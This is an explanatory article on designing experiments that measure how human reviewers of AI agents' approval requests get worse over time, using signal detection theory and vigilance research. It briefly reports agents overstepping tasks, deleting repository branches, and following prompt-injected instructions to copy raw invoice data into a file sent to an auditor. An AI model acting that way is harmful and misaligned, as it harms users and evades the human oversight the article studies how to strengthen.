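# Designing human-subject studies of how reviewers of AI output get worse at it

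## Reviewing an AI agent's actions, and what counts as getting worse at it

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running commands, sending messages or buying things. Some of those actions are hard to undo, so many agent products stop before a consequential step and ask a person to allow or deny it. That person is the reviewer, and the question is an approval request. The safeguard works only if the reviewer keeps judging well as the requests continue, and there are several reasons to suspect that reviewers don't. Testing this takes experiments on people, which are easy to get wrong, partly because the simplest number to collect, the share of requests that people approve, is a very poor measure of how well they judge.

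### The reviewer's task

In Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, a user describes a goal in plain language and an AI model turns it into commands for the user's computer. The user reviews a proposed command by reading it and then allowing or denying it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the original default required this approval before every file write and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system).

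A bad action is one that the reviewer should reject under a standard that the researchers fix in advance. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article from March 2026, lists four reasons that agents take bad actions. The agent may be overeager and do more than the user wanted. It may misjudge what a command will affect. It may follow instructions that someone planted in a file or web page it reads, an attack called prompt injection. Or the model may pursue a goal of its own, which Anthropic was not seeing in practice at the time. The company's incident log includes an agent that misread an instruction and deleted branches of a shared code repository.

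Some bad actions look harmless when the agent asks for approval. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent told to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead it to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and it then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The request shows the right recipient and an ordinary file name, but it doesn't show that the agent copied the raw rows into the file several steps earlier.

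Reviewers also disagree about which actions are bad. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a modelling paper on approval systems, reports only moderate agreement among reviewers on the riskiness of 125 agent actions (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). A study therefore has to set its standard for a bad action before anyone takes part. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, did so by scripting a simulated day of 18 agent actions, 11 that the assigned tasks required and 7 that went beyond them. Even a clear standard can differ from what people want. Of the 34 participants who ruled on every action themselves, 30 let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which counted as overreach, while only 7 let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Probably not all 30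 were reviewing badly, since many may have thought the call was a good idea.

Approving single actions is only one way to supervise an agent. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer by Passi and Singh that draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, distinguishes steering before a run, monitoring during it and auditing after it, and counts approval points as part of monitoring. For experiments, it helps to split monitoring further into answering approval requests and watching live. An approval request makes the agent wait until the reviewer answers. A reviewer who watches live has to notice problems unprompted, and doing nothing lets the action through. In the experiment in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants watched an agent carry out tasks and signalled approval by letting the playback continue or disagreement by skipping.

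Checking work only after the agent finishes avoids the interruptions, but the harm may already have happened, and the evidence may be missing. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, points out that the effects of an agent's actions may never appear in the code it delivers. A correct result can also hide a bad procedure. Passi and Singh describe an agent that was asked to average the speeds of a group of fruit flies. It used one fly's data for the whole group, but by luck the answer fell within the permitted tolerance, so a reviewer who checked only the output would have passed it.

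### What an approval rate can show

Anthropic reported in its March 2026 article that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97% by August and adds that a rate so high "suggests many users are clicking through reflexively". Users may be doing this, but the acceptance rate cannot establish that they are.

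Approval rate alone does not show how well a reviewer catches bad actions. If an agent never makes a mistake, a reviewer who approves everything unread saves time, loses nothing, and has the same 100% approval rate as a careful reviewer who studies each command. Now suppose the prevalence of bad actions, meaning their share of all actions under review, is 1%, so that 10 of 1,000 requests are bad. A reviewer who rejects 70 requests, including all 10 bad ones, has the same 93% approval rate as one who rejects 70 good requests and approves all 10 bad ones.

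Yan's results with human participants illustrate the same point. Participants who ruled on every action approved 94.1% of the required actions and about 40% of the overreach. Since 7 of the 18 actions were overreach, they approved roughly 73% overall. If the same people had judged with the same skill but only one action in a hundred had been overreach, they would have approved nearly 94%, about 20 points more.

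For the same reason, the rise from 93% to 97% is poor evidence of a decline. The agent may have made fewer mistakes, and the mix of users may have shifted. Users were also changing which commands reached them. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without approval. The company's comparison of plans with permission requests is more telling. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission requests, which Anthropic takes as a sign that people look harder at plans. That may be right, but a plan is a draft that users may want to change for many reasons, and plans may be wrong more often than routine commands.

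From August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans started by default in auto mode, where a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and risky) does most of this reviewing instead of a person. People still get approval requests if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, and Anthropic still recommends that they review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

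### A definition of degradation

To measure judgement, a study needs both the catch rate, which is the share of bad actions that the reviewer rejects, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of acceptable actions that the reviewer rejects. A reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate, so that rate isn't enough on its own. The software developer Alex Wauters made a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed about 409,000 of their decisions. In the game, 35.2% of players caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while blocking no more than one in five of the safe commands.

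Degradation is a decline in a reviewer's ability to tell bad actions from acceptable ones, measured against the reviewer's own earlier performance or against a randomly assigned comparison group. A reviewer can become more willing to approve actions without losing this ability. Researchers can score ability and willingness separately using signal detection theory, which *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies to the monitoring of AI systems.

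The definition excludes some things that look like degradation, such as failure at a task the reviewer could never do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of how agents treat users' files, notes that approval prompts show commands but not their effects. A request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. A reviewer who approves it in the morning and again in the evening has not got worse at reviewing.

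Hossain and colleagues measured how much the information shown to reviewers affects their decisions. They divided 80 participants among four versions of an approval screen and gave each person six bad and six legitimate requests. Participants who saw a conventional prompt approved 55.0% of the bad requests and 91.7% of the legitimate ones. Those whose screen restated the user's original restriction and explained the combined effect of the agent's steps approved 24.2% and 85.8%. Most of the improvement came from adding information, and the benefit of organising it better was statistically uncertain. The 55.0% approval rate shows that reviewers performed poorly with one kind of prompt, but it is not evidence that they got worse.

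A reviewer may also check less because the agent has proved reliable, which can be a reasonable use of attention rather than complacency. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often than newcomers but also interrupt the agent more often. That looks more like a change in how they review than a loss of skill.

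Reviewers' own reports are not enough to show whether they are getting worse. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python tasks with a coding agent that sometimes delivered code with a defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants rated their confidence in 43 of the solutions that still contained such a defect, and 34 of those ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5.

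### Suspected causes

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Theirs is a position paper and draws mostly on earlier research into automation, but it brings together many of the mechanisms that an experiment would have to tell apart. Five causes are the main suspects:

- Fatigue is a loss of attention or effort after long or demanding work.
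- Complacency is checking an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant.
- Habituation is a weakening response to a stimulus, such as an approval prompt, that keeps recurring.
- Time pressure leaves a reviewer less time than a sound decision needs.
- Manipulation is output shaped, by design or by training, to win approval by means other than being correct.

The rarity of bad actions makes matters worse, because a reviewer who almost never sees one has little reason to expect one in the next request.

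The popular term "approval fatigue" covers several causes of inattention. Anthropic uses it for people who stop paying close attention to what they approve. They might be tired, used to the prompt, or correct in expecting the command to be fine. The remedy depends on the cause, since a rest break should help a tired reviewer but do little for a rushed one.

### How an experiment isolates a decline

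In ordinary use, nobody knows exactly how many bad actions reviewers missed, so researchers deliberately add bad actions to the stream under review. They then know the right answer and when each bad action appears, and the actions need not endanger anything. Mitchell and colleagues call such planted errors canaries and suggest that employers also use them to find out when a reviewer needs a break.

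In a study of 1,053 paid testers published in August 2026, Anthropic changed a single permission prompt partway through each coding session to show a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers rejected the command in 143 cases (13.6%). The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The drop may well be degradation, but the design cannot confirm it. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so there is no earlier score for the same person, and the study can only compare people who saw the command early with other people who saw it late. Anthropic does not say that it randomly assigned testers to these groups. If it did not, the groups may have differed from the start, for instance because people who click quickly get through more prompts. Anthropic also does not give a false-alarm rate for the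 testers, and without one, a loss of ability cannot be distinguished from a growing readiness to approve.

Assigning participants to conditions at random deals with the first of these problems because, with enough people, differences in skill and caution tend to even out between the groups. But random assignment is easy to compromise. Yan randomly assigned participants to three permission systems, then recruited more people for only one of them to increase its numbers. Because later recruits may differ from early volunteers, Yan also reported the results for the original randomised sample.

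Instead of comparing groups, a study can test each person more than once. This cancels out stable differences between people, so it usually needs fewer participants, but earlier tasks help people do better on later ones. Dissanayake and colleagues ran two rounds of three tasks, each with one silent defect. Participants resolved 10 of 36 defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. By the second round, they had practiced and the researchers had shown them their first-round results, so learning would have hidden any decline caused by tiredness.

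Differences in task difficulty can also look like a decline in reviewing. In the same study, participants resolved 8% of silent defects on the hardest task and 75% on the easiest. If the hardest task had always come last, the results would have shown a decline even if no one had got worse at reviewing. Counterbalancing addresses this by varying the order across participants so that no task or condition always falls in the same place. Dissanayake and colleagues varied the order of both the task sets and the conditions, and Yan used two sequences of actions to keep the overreach from clustering at the end.

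To study how reviewing changes over a shift, researchers can use a comparison group to control for practice. Counterbalancing can't do this, because the last hour always comes after the first. Researchers might train everyone until their scores level off, then randomly assign them to two hours of reviewing or two hours of rest. Both groups then judge the same final batch of actions, which includes the same seeded bad ones. If the reviewing group is worse at telling bad actions from acceptable ones, the reviewing is the likely reason, though the result would not show whether tiredness or repetition caused the difference.

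The number of seeded bad actions also limits how precisely a study can measure each person's catch rate. With one per person, the rate can only be zero or 100%, and with six, as in the study by Hossain and colleagues, each miss lowers it by 17 points. If 1% of actions are bad, a reviewer has to see about 2,000 requests to encounter 20 bad ones. Yan's participants spent just under eight seconds on each decision when they ruled on every action, so 2,000 requests would take them more than four hours. Most studies avoid this by making bad actions far more common than they are at work. In the browser game, about 34% of the commands were threats, and Wauters cautions that such threats are rare in daily work and that the players knew it was a test.

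## Scoring a reviewer's decisions

Once researchers have settled which actions are bad, each of a reviewer's decisions has one of four outcomes. Each outcome has a name in signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study how people detect faint sights and sounds.

| | The action is bad | The action is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer rejects** | Hit | False alarm |
| **Reviewer approves** | Miss | Correct approval (textbooks call it a "correct rejection") |

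The catch rate is calculated from the first column alone and the false-alarm rate from the second alone. A change in the mix of good and bad actions therefore doesn't automatically change either rate, though it does automatically change the approval rate.

### Sensitivity and threshold

The theory assumes that every request leaves the reviewer with some impression of how suspicious the action is. Bad actions look more suspicious on average, but some look routine, and some acceptable actions look alarming. The impressions can be drawn as two overlapping bell curves of equal width, with the curve for bad actions further to the right. The reviewer has a cut-off on the horizontal axis and rejects any action that falls to the right of it.

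Sensitivity (d′, pronounced "d prime") is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. The threshold (c) is the distance from the midpoint between the peaks to the reviewer's cut-off. At zero the reviewer leans neither way, and a higher c means that they need more evidence before they reject. Both come from the two rates:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

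Here z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(10%) is −1.28.

Suppose a fresh reviewer catches 80% of bad actions and rejects 10% of acceptable ones. From these rates, the cut-off is 0.84 standard deviations below the peak for bad actions and 1.28 above the peak for acceptable actions. The distance between the peaks, d′, is therefore 2.12. The midpoint is 1.06 above the lower peak, so the cut-off's distance above the midpoint, c, is 0.22.

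Now suppose that after two hours the same reviewer catches only 60%. At least three different things could have happened:

| Reviewer | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Later, with a higher threshold | 60% | 3% | 2.13 | 0.81 |
| Later, with lower sensitivity | 60% | 10% | 1.54 | 0.51 |
| Later, inattentive for a quarter of requests | 60% | 7.5% | 1.69 | 0.59 |

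If false alarms have fallen to 3%, the reviewer still tells bad actions from acceptable ones as well as before and has only become more willing to approve. If false alarms are still at 10%, the reviewer has got worse at telling them apart. c rises in this case too, even though the reviewer rejects as many acceptable actions as before, because c is measured from the midpoint between the curves, which shifts when they move closer together. A rise in c alongside a fall in d′ is therefore weak evidence that someone has become more lenient.

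The term "conservative" is easy to misread here. Psychologists call a high threshold "conservative" because the person is reluctant to report a signal, so in approvals, a conservative reviewer in this sense lets more through.

A higher threshold can also be the right response to the situation. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, gives the standard formula for the best cut-off. In terms of approvals, a reviewer should reject when their impression is more than β* times as likely to come from a bad action as from an acceptable one, where

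β* = (share acceptable ÷ share bad) × (what is at stake in judging an acceptable action ÷ what is at stake in judging a bad one).

The stakes of an action are the value of deciding correctly about it plus the harm of deciding wrongly. Suppose that 1% of actions are bad and the stakes are the same for good and bad actions. Then β* is 99, and a reviewer with a d′ of 2.12 does best with a c of about 2.2, which catches only about 14% of bad actions. If the stakes are 99 times higher for bad actions, the best c is zero, and the same reviewer should catch 86% of bad actions and accept false alarms on 14% of good ones. Unless researchers tell participants how bad each kind of mistake is, participants have to guess where to set their threshold.

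d′ also depends on what the screen shows the reviewer. *Keeping an Eye on AI* distinguishes whether the cues to a problem are accessible from whether the person detects them, and d′ combines the two. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the group averages give a d′ of about 1.26 for the conventional prompt and 1.77 for the screen that explained the combined effect of the agent's steps. The threshold fell from 0.76 to 0.19. A study of degradation therefore has to hold both the screen and the difficulty of the actions constant over time.

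### Lapses of attention

The last row of the table describes a reviewer who sometimes stops reading but keeps clicking. *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task* (Gyles, Yamani and McCarley) treats answers during such lapses as guesses, since what is on the screen has no influence on them. If the fresh reviewer stops reading for a quarter of requests and approves all of those, the catch rate drops to 60% and the false-alarm rate to 7.5%. The reviewer's sensitivity and leniency are unchanged on the requests they read, but the formulas applied to these overall rates show lower sensitivity and more leniency.

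The two rates alone aren't enough to determine which explanation is right. As Gyles and colleagues point out, yes-or-no answers provide only two numbers for estimating four unknowns: sensitivity, threshold, how often the person lapses, and how often they guess "yes" when they do. Researchers can resolve this by varying the strength of the signals. In a study of approvals, they could seed bad actions that range from subtle (a script that gets slightly wider file access than it needs) to blatant (a command that wipes the user's home folder).

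Each explanation then predicts a different pattern. An attentive reviewer should catch nearly all the blatant actions, even with a fairly high threshold. A reviewer who is not paying attention a quarter of the time will miss about a quarter of them, however blatant they are. A higher threshold makes a reviewer miss mostly borderline cases, while lower sensitivity makes the catch rate rise more slowly as the actions become more obvious.

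This method has changed how some psychologists interpret the vigilance decrement, in which people detect fewer infrequent signals the longer they work on a task. Gyles and colleagues showed participants sets of four three-digit numbers and asked whether each set came from the higher of two ranges, as 20% did. In the last four minutes, compared with the first four, participants lapsed more and guessed "yes" less, but their estimates of the numbers were slightly more precise. The net effect on their answers was small. *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* applied a similar analysis to 356 people who judged the distance between pairs of dots at a forced pace of 40 per minute. It found decisive evidence that lapses increased and the threshold rose, and that sensitivity did not fall, although the researchers had chosen conditions that should reduce it.

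Studies that use the ordinary formulas often reach a different answer. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* reports that d′ fell steeply during an 18-minute task among participants who received no feedback (a standardised change of −1.09). Because d′ is calculated only from hits and false alarms, lapses may account for some of the drop.

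When reviewing AI agents, a reviewer who lapses and one whose judgement has weakened both let more bad actions through without a matching fall in false alarms, and both count as degraded under the definition used here. The distinction matters mainly for choosing a remedy, since clearer information on the screen will probably do little for someone who isn't reading it. Response times can help to tell the two apart, because an approval that arrives faster than anyone could read the command is likely a lapse.

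### When reviewers almost never raise a false alarm

The formulas can't be used when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. This happens often in short studies. A reviewer who sees six bad actions and catches all of them has a catch rate of 100%, but six is too few to show that they would never miss one. The usual fix, the log-linear correction, adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total, which turns six out of six into 6.5 out of 7, or 93%.

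The correction makes the score computable, but the result depends on how many actions the reviewer judged. A reviewer who makes no mistakes gets a d′ of about 2.9 on six bad and six acceptable actions, but about 3.9 on six bad and 60 acceptable actions. Researchers who compare early and late performance therefore need the two periods to match in both the number of bad actions and the number of acceptable ones.

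A more serious problem arises when false alarms are so rare that they can hardly fall any further. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of bad actions and rejects 0.5% of acceptable ones, which gives a d′ of 3.42. Later, the reviewer's threshold for rejecting an action rises while sensitivity stays the same, so the catch rate drops to 60% and the false-alarm rate to below 0.1%. If each period contains 100 acceptable actions, the most likely count of false alarms is zero both times. After the correction, d′ then appears to fall from 3.42 to 2.83, which looks like a substantial loss of ability even though the reviewer has only become more willing to approve.

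Agent approvals are especially prone to this problem. Anthropic's acceptance figures of 93% and later 97% mean that Claude Code users reject only 3% to 7% of permission requests, good and bad together, so false alarms have little room to fall. Vigilance research has had the same problem for decades. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of that research, describes a 2016 experiment by the psychologists Thomson, Besner and Smilek that exposed it. Participants watched a stream of words and responded whenever one named a four-legged animal. For one group, all the other words were ordinary nouns. For the other group, some of them were lures, which named animals without four legs, such as "canary" and "lobster". The lures caused enough false alarms that the false-alarm rate had room to fall.

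When Thomson and colleagues counted all the non-targets together, sensitivity seemed to decline over time in both groups. When they compared the four-legged animals only with the lures, the decline disappeared but the rise in threshold remained. They concluded that changes in people's willingness to respond can look like a loss of sensitivity, and that much of the evidence for such a loss was therefore unreliable.

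In *Can Vigilance Tasks Be Administered Online?*, Claypoole, Neigel and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment in a laboratory with 130 students and the same words. Each block of 100 words in the lure version contained ten four-legged animals, ten lures and 80 neutral words, and the whole task took about 12 minutes. The threshold rose again, but sensitivity also rose, on both d′ and A′, an alternative measure that had shown a decline in the original experiment. Part of the disagreement may come from A′ itself. Klein and Feltmate describe simulations in which A′ fell whenever the threshold moved away from neutral, even though true sensitivity had not changed. The log-linear method was much less affected.

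Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues (2017), in *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings*, object that lures turn a choice between two kinds of item into a choice among three. A participant may then use one cut-off between neutral words and lures and another between lures and targets, and d′ has three possible values instead of one. They add that near-zero false alarms distort c as well as d′, so they are no reason to favour a threshold explanation. They also cite a 1995 meta-analysis of 42 studies that found a substantial loss of sensitivity over time. Klein and Feltmate argue that an apparent loss can be an artefact, but that dismissing every such finding goes too far.

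Lures are still useful despite the objection about three kinds of item, though that objection is a good reason to plan the analysis in advance. A lure for an approval study might be a command that deletes a folder of temporary files the agent created. It looks much like a command that deletes the user's own work, but it is acceptable. Before collecting data, researchers would name the comparison between bad actions and lures as their main measure, and they would report routine actions separately. They should also expect lures to change the task, since people who saw lures in the laboratory replication detected fewer of the real targets.

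*Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) proposes a task meant to avoid the problem. People watch a stream of images and respond when one stays on screen slightly longer than usual (1,120 milliseconds instead of 800). Performance drops within about three minutes, so researchers can produce the decline several times in one session and collect more data on it. False alarms have been rare in this task too, but the paper suggests making them more common by changing the instructions, the rewards or the share of targets.

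They also warn against tasks in which people respond to almost every item and must hold back on rare ones, because a mistake there may be a failure to stop a habitual movement. This applies directly to approval prompts, where the habitual movement is clicking "allow". A study could reduce this problem by having reviewers press one of two equally convenient keys, and by varying which key means "allow" across participants.

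Two later experiments from the same laboratory suggest that the way people respond may affect the result. In *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement* (Skinner, Ruacho and colleagues, 2025), 56 people responded only to the images shown for longer, and d′ fell while the threshold rose. In *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement* (Skinner, Cook and colleagues, 2026), participants judged every image as short or long. The threshold rose again, but d′ did not change significantly. Missing answers became more common over time, but because every image required an answer, the researchers could count them separately and rule them out as the main cause of the higher threshold. The image durations also differed between the two experiments, so the response rule may not explain why d′ fell in only one of them. Still, approval requests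 are closer to the second design, since the agent waits for an explicit answer.

Klein and Feltmate cite a 1970 review whose advice on the floor problem is still useful. It recommended signals weak enough to keep d′ between 1 and 2, false-alarm rates above about 2%, and measurements at several thresholds, which researchers can obtain by asking people how confident they are in each answer. Following this advice makes a study less realistic, because a reviewer who meets a suspicious-looking request every minute and rates their confidence each time is doing a different job from someone who approves routine commands all afternoon.

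### Who decides that an action is bad

All these scores depend on the researchers' standard. If a reviewer disagrees with it, the disagreement lowers d′ just as a real mistake would. The problem is worse if reviewers change their minds partway through. Suppose a participant decides after an hour that phoning the airport on the user's behalf is fine, and approves it from then on. The study will record a falling catch rate, although the participant is applying their new standard correctly.

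There is good evidence that people change their goals or standards after they see results. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, run at Microsoft, of how people check the work of a web-browsing agent. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm. In the first study, participants gave the agent several tasks at once and reviewed what it did. Several then changed their goal, for instance by adding dishes to an order once they saw the menu. One noticed that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes and decided that this was "probably good enough".

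Another task asked how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ticket prices varied from day to day, and the three participants who noticed this each wanted the calculation to use a different price. One wanted the average price, another the highest and the third the weekend price, so no answer key written in advance could have suited all three.

The researchers also changed how they scored decisions in the second study. Participants could say that an answer was correct, incorrect, or that they had insufficient information to confirm it. The team had planned to score these responses simply as right or wrong, but realised during the study that "insufficient" was a reasonable response for several tasks. Before the analysis began, one of the researchers decided which tasks those were. This was a sensible fix, but such a change can alter the catch rate even when participants'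 behaviour stays the same.

The simplest safeguard for a study of degradation is to base the main score on actions that break an explicit instruction, and to train participants until they can apply that instruction. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* counts blocking something that breaks no written rule as a false alarm, and says that a person with doubts should raise them with whoever has the authority to decide. Approval screens would need a third button for that, and four participants in Microsoft's first study asked for an option beyond accepting or rejecting. Researchers would have to decide beforehand how to score it.

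It also helps to ask participants at the end to judge some of the same actions again, without time pressure, and explain their reasons. Participants who still call an action acceptable probably disagree with the standard, while those who now see the problem probably missed it the first time. Whether a study should score people against what the task authorised or what they personally want depends partly on which better represents real work.

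### Why speed and confidence are not enough

The rest of the Microsoft research shows why it is risky to measure how long reviewers take or how sure they feel instead of seeding bad actions and agreeing on a standard, even though time and confidence are easier to measure.

In the first study, people missed small errors with large effects when they worked from the existing trace, a long record of the agent's steps. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at the aquarium task ended with a wrong answer. One participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website but said "I'm just gonna trust it" and carried on.

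A better trace might help reviewers, but it could also make their decisions worse. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which uses d′ and c to study language models that review other models' recommendations, describes two possible effects of a rigorous-looking trace. It may make errors harder to spot, which would lower d′, or it may give the reviewer more steps to doubt, which would lower the threshold and lead to more rejections of correct work.

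Microsoft's second study compared three summaries of the trace. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text that linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary was tested on different tasks, so the differences may partly reflect how hard the tasks were. People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process had looked reasonable.

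For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into a new interface and tested it against the original on 12 new people. Each person judged two correct and two incorrect answers with each interface. When participants correctly identified an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the original. Overall accuracy rose only slightly, from 72.9% to 77.1%. When participants wrongly accepted an incorrect answer, they were more confident with the new interface (4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6). With so few people, all of these estimates are imprecise, and the plausible values for the gain in speed include zero.

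One can also work out the counts behind the accuracy figures from the published averages. Participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface. The whole improvement came from false alarms, which fell from two in 24 with the old interface to none with the new one. After the log-linear correction, the pooled d′ rises from 1.38 to 2.15, but this large increase comes from a difference of only two decisions.

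With the new interface, people worked faster and felt more confident, but they still accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers, the same number as before. Time and confidence alone would have made the interface look like a success. The researchers could count these mistakes only because they knew in advance which answers were wrong. For the same reason, a study of approval requests needs to include bad actions that the researchers have planted.

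## Fatigue and time on task

Researchers can seed bad actions throughout a session to measure whether a reviewer catches fewer of them over time. A falling catch rate may be due to fatigue, but boredom and sleepiness can also lower it. If the reviewer is still learning the job, improvement from practice may hide the effect of fatigue.

Fatigue here means a decline that sustained work causes and rest reverses. Boredom comes from monotony, so a change of task may relieve it as well as rest does. Sleepiness comes from lost sleep or the time of day, so a reviewer can be sleepy from the first request of the morning, and a fifteen-minute break won't make up for a bad night's sleep. In *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) make a related distinction between arousal, the body's general level of wakefulness, and vigilance, the ability to monitor for rare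 but critical events. Vigilance depends on arousal, but people can also lose focus on a task while wide awake.

Sleepiness is fairly easy to measure separately with the psychomotor vigilance task, in which people respond as fast as they can whenever a timer appears. Klein and Feltmate report that even three-minute versions detect the effects of lost sleep, and that people hardly improve with practice. Researchers could therefore give the test before a reviewing session to find out who arrived sleepy.

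### Mackworth's clock

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why British Air Force operators were missing German submarines on their airborne radar. In his laboratory version of the job, observers in a monotonous setting watched a fine line, like the hand of a clock, move around a white background in regular steps. They had to report when it occasionally made a double jump. Over a two-hour watch, detection dropped steeply in the first half hour and more gradually after that.

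According to Hemmerich and colleagues, most later studies that trace the decline in performance over time have found a pattern similar to the one in Mackworth's 1948 study. A study that compares the first hour with the second would therefore miss much of the decline.

Mackworth also found that the decline shrank or disappeared when people took a half-hour break, received a telephone call during the watch, or were told how well they were doing. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect. Fatigue alone does not easily explain the effect of the telephone call, since taking a call is not much of a rest.

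A later experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe raises the same doubt. Participants watched a similar clock while pressing buttons in response to occasional flashes of light. As time went on, those who worked without interruption caught fewer signals and responded more slowly to the flashes. Both changes were much smaller in a group that was interrupted for 30 seconds every five minutes. Half a minute seems like very little time to recover from exhaustion, so the interruptions may have worked by breaking the monotony.

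### Why performance falls

Researchers still disagree about what causes the decline. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, introduce a collection of new studies and conclude that no single theory fully explains it.

According to resource-depletion theories, attention declines because demanding work uses up a limited supply of it. Underload theories instead attribute the decline to monotony, because watching for rare events is so dull that people become less alert and their attention wanders from the task. In resource-control theories, people gradually lose control of their attention, and more of it drifts to unrelated thoughts. In opportunity-cost theories, the decline is a kind of choice, in which people keep weighing the task against other things they could be thinking about and put in less effort as it comes to seem less worthwhile.

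These theories make some different predictions. Rann and Almor (2025), in *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, explain that depletion should hurt performance most when items arrive quickly, while underload should hurt it most when they arrive slowly. If people are reallocating effort, one task may improve while another gets worse, or their readiness to respond may shift. Rann and Almor had 123 people do a detection task while tracking a target in a driving simulator, and concluded that they needed elements of all three theories to explain the results.

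Incentives offer another test of whether depleted capacity causes the decline, since a good reason to care shouldn't do much to restore capacity. Lupiáñez and colleagues point to two recent studies in which greater motivation and interest reduced mind wandering or the use of other media during the task, as well as the drop in performance. They take this as evidence for the role of motivation over depleted capacity. Mackworth's failure to improve performance by urging people on doesn't necessarily conflict with this, because an instruction to try harder may not make a dull task feel more worthwhile.

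A study of approval requests could test whether reviewers are depleted or holding back effort. Near the end of a long session, the researchers might offer a randomly chosen half of the reviewers an unexpected bonus for accurate decisions. If those reviewers' sensitivity (d′) returned to its early level without rest, they still had the ability and had been holding back effort. If it stayed low, depletion would be more plausible. A partial recovery would be harder to interpret, since tired people can often manage a short burst of effort.

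### Designs that isolate fatigue

The basic design divides a session into equal blocks, each with the same numbers of bad and acceptable actions. This makes scores comparable across blocks and keeps the prevalence of bad actions constant. If bad actions became rarer late in the session, reviewers would have a good reason to become less suspicious. The blocks should also be fairly short, so that researchers can see a steep early drop in scores.

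Giving each participant a different random order keeps the harder actions from clustering in the last block, but complete randomisation can put two bad actions in one block and ten in another. A safer method is to fix the number of bad actions per block and then randomise which ones appear in each.

Researchers need to assign breaks at random. If reviewers choose their own, those who feel worst will probably stop most often, and breaks may appear useless or even harmful. Because a break relieves boredom as well as fatigue, it is useful to compare the reviewers who rest and those who keep working with a third group, who switch to a different but equally demanding task. If the third group recovers as much as the group that rested, boredom was probably the problem.

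A comparison group that joins only for the final block also controls for time of day, because both groups start that block at the same hour. The comparison group should spend the wait on something undemanding in the same building. Neither group should know exactly when the session will end, since people often become more alert when they know they are almost done.

The main suspects then lead to roughly these predictions for reviewers who have worked throughout:

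| Main influence | Compared with late starters in the final block | After a rest | After switching to a different demanding task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Worse | Recovery | Little recovery |
| Boredom | Worse | Recovery | Recovery |
| Sleepiness from the time of day | About the same | Little recovery | Little recovery |
| Learning | Better | Little change | Little change |

Real results are unlikely to be this clean, because a reviewer can be tired, bored and still learning all at once.

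### How learning hides fatigue

Rann and Almor point out that practice can mask, delay or cancel out a decline in performance. Performance may rise during the first few blocks and fall later, or fall at first and recover as people get used to the work. In either case, a researcher who compares only the first and last blocks could find no difference. Rann and Almor had participants practise the detection task alone before combining it with driving, which made a later decline easier to see.

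An experiment on fake product reviews shows that the other signs of tiredness can be misleading. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked 288 people in the UK to judge 50 reviews of household products. Half were genuine Amazon reviews and half came from OpenAI's o1 model. Each person saw the reviews in a different random order and got no feedback. The task took about ten minutes.

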